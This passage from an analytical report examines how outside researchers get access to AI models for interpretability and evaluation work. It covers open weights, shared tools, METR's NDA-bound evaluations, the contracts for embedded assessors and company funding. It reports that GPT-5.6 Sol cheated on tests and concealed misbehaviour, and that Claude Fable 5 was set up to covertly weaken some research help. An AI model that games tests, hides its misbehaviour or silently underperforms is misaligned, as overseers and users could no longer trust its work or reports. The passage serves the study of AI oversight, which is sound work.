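| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

"Not enough" in the bottom row applies only to the access companies sell, since Anthropic's own staff read and change Claude's activations. The row above it matters for outsiders who edit prompts to find out why Claude behaved as it did. They can show that an edit changed the answer, but not whether the model or a hidden instruction was responsible.

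One objection is that only closed models have the most advanced abilities. Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance is generally a poor reason to choose a closed model, because the performance claims themselves rest on unstable and undisclosed systems. This is a good answer for language experiments. It is less convincing in safety research, where researchers may want to know whether a particular commercial model can tell when it is being tested, and can't simply study a more open model instead.

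### Questions that need more than open weights

Open weights make a model much easier to study. A downloaded copy doesn't change, and researchers can run it outside any product and read all its activations. But they can't learn from the weights alone how the model came to work as it does. For that, they may need the training data or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They may also need several versions trained from different random starting points, to see which features of a model are accidents of one training run.

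Anthropic's investigation of Claude's unexpected Russian answers ended with a search of the training data. Outside researchers could run a similar search for the Pythia, OLMo or SmolLM model families, whose makers also released their data, training code and checkpoints. They couldn't for Llama, Gemma or Qwen, whose makers published the finished parameters but not the full training data.

Missing training data can also undermine studies that aren't about training. If a model saw the test questions during training, researchers trying to explain its reasoning may instead be explaining its recall. They would have trouble ruling this out for most open-weight models. The best-documented models are also not the most widely used, so researchers often have to choose between the two.

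### The models in published papers

Two published counts partly show which models researchers choose, though neither covers interpretability as a whole. Dong and colleagues counted papers from all kinds of language research. Among the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight language model, about 66% used one from Meta, mostly Llama, about 38% used Alibaba's Qwen, and 19% used a Google model. These shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used several models. The median model size was 8 billion parameters. Models with 7 billion parameters appeared in 12,198 papers, while those with 70 billion, the most popular large size, appeared in 4,605.

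In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on how language models handle grammar, 140 of which examined internal mechanisms. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of all the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two models related to BERT together accounted for 62%.

Graichen and colleagues think BERT dominates because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions, so company secrecy isn't needed to explain its dominance. The number of papers peaked in 2022, when BERT was already old but ChatGPT had barely appeared, and they see researchers moving towards a wider range of models. Still, a company's decision to release one convenient model seems to have shaped this subfield for years.

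Researchers also keep using old models because earlier work has already described some of the models' circuits, which are sets of components that work together on a task. Researchers can check interpretability methods against these known circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a study from October 2026, makes this kind of comparison and uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, for three of its tasks. Each new study of an old model gives later researchers more reason to use it.

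*MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, shows the drawback of this habit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose four open-weight models that varied in size, maker, ability and prominence in the field. They then measured how often each model gave the right answer, because explaining how a model does a task makes little sense if it can't do the task.

| Model | Parameters | Completing a sentence with the right name | Multiple choice about colours | Addition | Easier school science | Harder school science |
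|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

In the name task, a model reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave an apple to someone, and it should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well but fails at every other task in the table. Researchers can learn a lot from it about how a network keeps track of names, but not about how a network answers science questions. Mueller and colleagues also warn that GPT-2 small may use different kinds of mechanisms than larger models do. They included the multiple-choice and science tasks because few interpretability researchers had studied them, and they worried that repeated work on the same tasks would produce methods that succeed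 only on those tasks.

### How ready-made tools steer research

Convenient software has a similar effect. TransformerLens, a free programming library that Nanda originally developed, lets researchers store and change a model's activations with a few lines of code, but only for the models it supports. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which replicates an earlier study of how models handle true and false statements, uses the library's versions of GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

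Sparse autoencoders make researchers more dependent on particular models, because an autoencoder trained on one layer of one model generally doesn't work on other layers or models. A researcher applying the method to a new model has to collect a huge number of activations and train an autoencoder for each layer they want to study. For Gemma, they can instead download autoencoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections. Barez and colleagues list the two Gemma Scope collections and Llama Scope, a similar one for Llama, among the main open resources. OpenAI also trained autoencoders on GPT-4, but outsiders can't apply them because they can't read GPT-4's activations.

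The clearest sign that ready-made autoencoders draw researchers to Google's Gemma models is *The Model Organism Lottery*, which used a Gemma model and relied on such autoencoders. Gemma models also appear in the 113-dataset study of probes, in the *MIB* benchmark and in CHIVE's test of three interpretability tools. This is more often than expected if interpretability resembled language research generally, where fewer than one paper in five uses a Google model. But these are well-known examples, not a random sample, and Gemma's range of sizes would attract researchers even without the autoencoders.

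Groups that study the same network with the same autoencoders can compare their results directly and build on one another's findings, and sharing lets university teams run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. But any peculiarity of Gemma, or any flaw in DeepMind's training of the autoencoders, will show up in many papers at once. Ten studies that use Gemma Scope are therefore weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in general than ten studies that use separately trained ones. Dong and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI, whose models appear in 95% of the papers that use a closed model from the three main companies.

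A company that releases good tools for one model makes research on that model cheaper, so researchers with limited budgets will study it more. Google could have this effect without intending it.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Studying an open model in place of a closed one makes sense only if some findings carry over to the closed one. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the assumption behind this, the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. They argue that if it were false, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, because researchers would have to start again with every network.

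Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding carries over, partly because it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit. He suggests five things that could match:

- the job that the components do
- the point in training at which they appear
- their position in the network
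- their connections to other components
- the geometry of their parameters

Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on a very simple mechanism. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. Some heads concentrate on the word immediately before, and Trott scored each head by how much it did so:

score = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

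Here A(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens, which can be words or parts of words. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

He calculated this for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each size with different random starting points and 16 checkpoints of each version. Heads of this kind appeared at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent, especially between models of different sizes, so a finding such as "models develop these heads early in training" applied across the models much better than "the head is in layer 3" would have.

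Trott ran the analysis on a laptop, but it depended on checkpoints and repeated training runs that few makers of large commercial models would release. The evidence also concerns a basic mechanism in small models trained on the same data, which is close to the most favourable case for universality.

A model's design can matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six models. Some of the models used grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Their circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and disabling those heads cleanly stopped the circuits. In models of similar size with the older multi-head design, the circuits were more spread out, varied with the input and were harder to disable.

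GPT-2 and Pythia have the older design, while Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 have the newer one. A finding about GPT-2 might therefore not hold even for a small Llama model. The result also suggests that a small model could be a good guide to a much larger one with the same design. To use a small model this way, an outsider would need to know the larger model's design, but companies disclose very little about how they build closed models.

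In Nanda's partial replication on Qwen of Anthropic's Claude experiments, the broad claims held up better than several of the specific ones. This fits Trott's results reasonably well, but one comparison between two models can't establish a pattern. Trott also mentions the hypothesis that larger models trained on more data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If so, a large open-weight model should be a better guide to Claude than GPT-2 is.

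Researchers could test whether findings from open-weight models apply to closed ones by running the same experiment on both. Only a closed model's owner can do that without special permission, so companies control much of the evidence on this question.

### Shared computers for open models

A researcher who can download a model but can't run it can do little with it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, so running it generally takes several expensive processors. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of different kinds of model is spread across institutions, on a scale from 0 (equal use by all) to 1 (use by only one). In 2026 the figure was 0.90 for open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for small ones.

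Shared research services reduce this problem. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, eDIF, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a programming tool made for this purpose, and sends it to the service, which runs it on its own copy of the model and returns the requested activations. The experiment can also change activations partway through the computation, so researchers can test for causes as well as look for patterns.

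These services make large open-weight models easier to study, but they can't host a closed model unless its owner supplies the parameters. They also can't provide training data or checkpoints that a model's maker never released. They may further concentrate research on a few popular models, because a researcher without a large computer can only study what the service hosts. A company could in principle run a similar service for a closed model without handing over its parameters, and some proposals for deeper access rely on this.

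### Limits on Claude as a research tool

Interpretability researchers also use closed models as assistants to write code, describe model components and run experiments. In June 2026 the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata complained that Anthropic might be limiting Claude's help with machine learning research without telling users. Anthropic had introduced hidden limits, according to its documents, but it said they targeted something much narrower than machine learning research in general.

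The limits came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. If a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, the company would secretly make Claude's help less effective. According to the original system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, lightly retraining the model or using steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic told users when Fable's cybersecurity and biology restrictions moved them to a weaker model, but the limits on language model development were "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026).

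A hidden limit is a serious problem for research even if it rarely applies. A researcher who asked Claude to implement an idea and got a deliberately weakened version might wrongly conclude that the idea didn't work, and nothing in their records would reveal the cause. Anyone measuring Claude's research ability would also be measuring the model and the concealed limit together, which is an extreme case of the credit assignment problem. Critics raised concerns about the effect on outside testing and public-interest research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model which gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned".

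The day after the release, Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, gives three examples of what the limits cover: building systems for a model's initial training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Developers who used Claude through their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to answer.

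Interpretability isn't among the examples, and Anthropic said the limits should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But it also said it had put robustness and coverage first to release Fable sooner, and would work on precision later. An interpretability team that trains its own models across several machines, for example to study how circuits form, could plausibly trigger a filter meant for Anthropic's competitors. With the visible version, the team would at least know which answers came from the weaker model and could leave them out of its results.

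## METR's evaluations of OpenAI models under a nondisclosure agreement

Some outsiders test closed models before or soon after release, under a contract with the maker. The best documented of these contracts are METR's. METR is the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to audit its July 2026 security incident. It tests what models can do and how they behave, which isn't interpretability research, but it describes its contract terms alongside its findings, and a company could write the same terms into an agreement to study a model's activations.

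### The independence note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In an opening note on independence, METR says that it worked under "a standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post".

OpenAI gave METR four things for the evaluation:

- the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards
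- the model's raw chain of thought, meaning the unedited reasoning it writes before it answers
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the software around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier study of risks at several companies

METR used both versions through an API. It could read more of the model's output than a customer can, but none of the listed access would have let it read activations or train a linear probe.

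On its own, the approval clause would allow OpenAI's press officers to rewrite an evaluation of OpenAI's product. METR says in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that reviewers would look for confidential material and intellectual property, and would leave conclusions about safety and risk alone. METR considers this kind of review very reasonable, because it lets companies share technical details with an evaluator without those details spreading further. It also says that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered problematic.

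Readers have to take METR's word for this, since they can't compare the drafts. But the report does contain things that a press officer with a free hand would probably have softened. METR wrote that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. (It also counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had detected such incidents and shared them.)

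METR also disclosed in the footnote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's reviewers had to approve the post containing this warning, which is a small point in their favour.

The informal understanding reflected how OpenAI's reviewers intended to act, but if they changed their minds, only the contract limited them. A routine report gives them little reason to change their minds, so only a finding that could seriously hurt the company would test the understanding. METR does not describe such a case.

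METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. This exception helps considerably with tests of behaviour, because anyone can rerun a coding test once a model is on sale. It would help an interpretability team much less, because the activations of a closed model stay private after release. Under the same terms, OpenAI could block any conclusion about risk that relied on those activations.

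### The redactions in the GPT-5 report

METR had worked under a similar arrangement in August 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: some details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

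That is probably right, but the checklist was also part of METR's evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to it had made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. The conclusion stayed the same, but readers couldn't see part of the evidence for it, so they had less information than METR for judging whether those answers should have reassured it.

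### Redaction rights that Anthropic used

The removals from the GPT-5 report were minor compared with those from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

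Anthropic redacted some of the evidence but left the main conclusions alone, which is much better than blocking the report. Still, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have read it differently, and the public can't check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a similar concern six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment", because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

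METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that risks from automated AI research were low and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included a staff survey's small sample and framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had redaction rights over that review too.

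A different arrangement lets the evaluator judge whether the redactions are justified. METR (2025) saw the evidence behind the public version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers still depend on METR's judgement, but they at least have an outside opinion on whether the secrecy was reasonable.

### How an unused veto can affect a report

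OpenAI could veto some of METR's possible conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, though nothing in METR's account suggests that it did. The veto could still have had an effect, because evaluators who know about it can adjust their work long before OpenAI's lawyers see a draft.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 unflattering claims to make, and the company would object to two of them. The evaluator can't tell which two, decides that six look risky, and leaves out all six. If the two are among them, the company receives 14 claims, approves every one and can truthfully say that it has never blocked anything. The evaluator has dropped three times as many claims as the company would have. (These numbers are invented.)

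The same caution can shape what evaluators study. A team with a few weeks of access might skip analyzing the company's private monitoring records, because it may never be allowed to publish the analysis, and instead run tests whose results it knows it can release. This selection would happen when the team chooses its questions, so comparing drafts with published reports would not reveal it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides evidence of self-restraint, even though no company had the right to approve the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before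 publication. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones. OpenAI accepted these terms months before it required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, so its terms seem to depend on the project and haven't simply loosened over time.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

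Cutting a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing. It would bias the report only if METR was more willing to keep flattering claims that were just as weak, and METR doesn't discuss those. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may well have been harmless. But METR made them without any company having to object, and a company's right to veto publication would lead to omissions in the same way, even if the company never used it.

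The companies could also withdraw without any announcement at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. Since the private reports came first, a company could have withdrawn after reading one it disliked. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were left out without a note.

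A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems largely true of METR's position in early 2026, although public pressure on the companies to accept outside evaluators grew after the July incident. Sponsors' vetoes over drug trials raise a similar problem, and that field has better records.

### METR's work without company involvement

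Comparing METR's reports written with and without a company's cooperation is a poor way to detect the influence of contracts, because the two groups cover different developers' models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. All 12 partnership reports concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while the other three concern publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any difference in tone between the two groups could be due to the models as easily as the contracts.

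The list doesn't cover everything METR has tested, either. METR's 2025 progress report mentions evaluations of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, none of which has a separate report on the list. The omissions may be innocent, because METR publishes some measurements on a dashboard and companies discuss some of its work in their system cards.

METR's sensible precautions against leaks would make it hard for outsiders to count the evaluations that began but never led to a publication, even with METR's goodwill. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

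METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It takes no funding from them and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from grants and gifts, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. The companies do give it significant free use of their models. A company that disliked a report couldn't cut METR's salaries, but it could refuse to let METR see the next model before release, which is access that no donor can replace.

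### The contracts OpenAI signed in November 2026

OpenAI began to set terms for a wider group of assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI promised "employee-like access" that month, but in October it was still finalising the contracts and had just dismissed METR's technical contact for the July incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that it had already started giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments.

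On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR would first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, but the two sides had only "preliminarily agreed" on another assessment, of the company's monitoring.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week study, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully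 affected its conclusions, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI declined.

A stricter clause bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. As with the imaginary company that published nothing about its newest models, this could skew the public record even if OpenAI disregarded what the results showed. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. That would make it harder for OpenAI's managers to hide a bad result, but it would not better inform the public.

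Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people working at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. Its written terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, are close to METR's informal understanding with OpenAI. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot.

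Assessors find it harder to publish what staff tell them. Apollo can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), when employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Like the October dismissals, this rule may discourage staff from passing on alarming findings. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects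 to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Goodfire, the interpretability specialist, seems to have the arrangement least directed at the public. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and says that Goodfire will also publish findings "as the collaboration progresses". Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its researchers can now examine activations that other outsiders can't, and their findings can serve their main purpose, helping OpenAI fix its training runs, without being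 published.

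## Company money and authorship in AI research

METR takes no money from AI companies, but many AI researchers do, and many others work for those companies. Several studies have counted these ties or compared what company and university researchers work on. These ties give researchers a reason to prefer some results, but finding out whether their results differ takes another kind of study.

### How common company ties are

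For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing. They recorded a conflict of interest if a paper had at least one author at a company, which they identified by searching affiliations for company names such as OpenAI and abbreviations such as "GmbH". By this measure, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at two leading conferences, EMNLP (35%) and ACL (32%), and much lower at workshops (18%).

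By Bosten and Kleinberg's narrow definition, people have a conflict of interest if others rely on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make it less reliable, whether or not they act on that interest. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether these conflicts do any harm. They propose only that the field's main association require authors to declare them, as journals commonly do.

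Only 1,574 of the papers came entirely from company authors, so about nine in ten of the papers with a conflict were collaborations. The rule treats a doctoral student with one co-author at Google the same as a Google team testing Google's own product. It also misses a professor who has a large company grant but no company co-author.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. Of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, 10% named a company. At the language processing conferences ACL and EMNLP, the figure was 11%, about a third of what Bosten and Kleinberg found at the same two conferences by counting affiliations over a longer period. Much of the gap is probably because company employees have little reason to thank their employer for a grant. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite a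 study that used a broader definition and found that 59% of journal papers on the ethics and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to a big technology company.

Industry ties may also be very unevenly spread among researchers. In social media research, the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the industry funding and collaboration that *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) measured.

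### What company and university researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, then used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The model sorted these by title and abstract into eight categories, including interpretability and transparency. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers gave each institution a share of the paper.

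Strauss and colleagues conclude that company safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, and neglects what happens once people use them. In a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, only 4% of company papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, medical use or copyright. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy of prioritising extreme future risks. They cite Anthropic's interpretability programme as an example of misplaced priorities, because the company was announcing work on Claude's inner workings while documenting that criminals were already misusing Claude.

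The comparison with universities makes the commercial explanation less convincing. Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same risks. The individual topics are more informative. Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
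| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies wrote relatively little about misinformation, but almost as much as the universities about errors. The reason may be commercial, since paying customers notice errors. Companies may also simply work on faults they can fix, while universities work on effects they can study from outside, and the counts are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

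Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations each, while university papers averaged 22. If company papers are biased, the bias will therefore reach more readers than it would in the same number of university papers.

Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project, and their main recommendation is that companies should disclose more data. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported their work. One author, Tim O'Reilly, is also affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, so the paper would have a conflict under Bosten and Kleinberg's rule. These ties don't make the paper's counts wrong, but they are a reason to check them. The same applies to work by authors affiliated with AI companies.

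### How money reaches interpretability

Company money influences which interpretability results are published most directly through salaries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ the teams behind many of the field's best-known tools, and these researchers depend on their employer for their pay and access to its models.

Companies also pay people who aren't yet on staff. Anthropic runs a four-month AI safety fellowship that covers interpretability, among other subjects. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow over the four months. Applications have since opened for a group expected to start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

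The aim of the fellowship is a public output such as a paper. Anthropic does not mention company approval of papers in its call for applications, though a fellow's contract might require it. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, an unusually useful figure because it gives a rough idea of how many projects never became papers. A published list of the unfinished projects and their findings would be more useful still, since some may have failed for mundane reasons and others may have produced null results.

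Anthropic also made full-time offers to more than 40% of earlier fellows. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists job offers among the ways industry can bias research, often without the researcher noticing. A fellow who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the company even if nobody there asks to see a draft. But an Anthropic fellow produced the CHIVE study, which found that the company's new tool gave no help, so this incentive doesn't necessarily stop fellows from reporting bad news.

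The fellowship probably has a clearer effect on which models people study. Fellows mostly use open-weight models and services that any customer can buy, so Anthropic funds a good deal of research on models other than Claude, at least when the research involves activations.

Some programmes are run independently but take guidance from company researchers. MATS, the nonprofit whose scholars helped Nanda rebuild the Jacobian lens, ran a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 with mentors who included researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The fellowship paid $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Mentors can influence which questions fellows choose even if their companies spend nothing.

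Companies also support research by offering free or discounted use of their models. OpenAI subsidises API credits for researchers who study the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society, and especially wants to help those with little institutional funding. The credits can pay for experiments with prompts, or for an AI assistant that helps with research on an open-weight model, but not for a linear probe on one of OpenAI's own models.

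Charities and governments can fund research without a company's involvement, although a foundation may also have a view on what researchers should find. Strauss and colleagues' grants are an example from safety research generally.

Start-ups that sell interpretability have different interests from the large AI companies. A firm whose product is an interpretability method could lose customers if the method proved no better than a simple baseline, a risk that Google didn't face with sparse autoencoders. Moller's *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* cites Goodfire as a firm that presents itself as a neutral interpreter but is "still selling intelligibility". Such a firm might readily publish unflattering findings about a client's model, if its contract allowed, because they would show that its tools work.

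Moller's main example is Anthropic's post on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a button at the top inviting the reader to try Claude. Moller doesn't claim that Anthropic fabricates results, and expects any bias to come from emphasis and tone. A paper that finds a mechanism inside a model also suggests to readers that its authors understand the model and can be trusted to manage it. (Moller has a stake in this argument too, having just launched a publication that offers to report on the field free of commercial pressure.)

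### Research on company websites

Counts of conference papers miss much of the interpretability research done by companies. Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* and its two 2026 methods for reading activations on its own sites, and DeepMind's team posted its negative result on research forums. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing more through their own channels, which could partly explain why the share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

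In their survey, Barez and colleagues print citations of formally published work in orange and everything else in green, including preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. They warn that green doesn't mean poor quality, since some of this work comes from leading organisations and may have gone through substantial internal review. Readers can't tell from the colours how much company work skips peer review, because university preprints are green too.

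Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a research database that covers most preprints, so they had to collect the company's research from its website. This came to the equivalent of 62 papers after they divided credit among institutions. Some of these may also have appeared at conferences, and OpenAlex may have failed to link them to Anthropic, but a count based on the database alone would have credited the company with no papers.

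Peer review might have caught some problems, such as weak baselines. But publishing on a website can make negative results easier to share, because researchers don't have to persuade an editor that a failure is interesting. The main drawback is that nobody outside the company has to approve the work, unless the company arranges outside reviews, as Anthropic did for the Jacobian lens.

### What would count as evidence of bias

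The share of authors with company ties does not measure bias, because it would be the same whether or not those authors reported their results fairly. Company money may also improve research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can take on more novel questions. And authors with company ties do publish conclusions unwelcome to companies. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested", although several of them list the AI company Martian as an affiliation and one lists Anthropic.

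Comparisons of research topics, like the one by Strauss and colleagues, can suggest that companies leave some subjects unstudied. They don't show whether a company's findings on a subject are more favourable than those of other researchers.

To test whether company links affect results, researchers would need to compare company-linked and independent tests of the same method, such as sparse autoencoders, on similar tasks. Someone would first remove the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements from each paper. Other people who didn't know where the papers came from would then record how strong each paper's baseline was and whether the method beat it. They could also rate how confidently each abstract was worded, which would test Moller's suspicion about tone. Everyone would have to agree on the rules before looking at the papers.

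The choice of baseline needs particular care, as the dispute over Anthropic's 2024 probing study showed. If company researchers' methods beat baselines more often because the researchers chose weaker ones, their study designs would be biased. With equally strong baselines, selective publication would be a likelier explanation, though better engineering could produce the same gap.

University researchers also favour their own inventions. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* uses the term "preference bias" for results that unduly reflect what the researchers wanted to find, and nobody needs a company salary to want a method to succeed. Suppose 80 studies gave these results (the numbers are invented):

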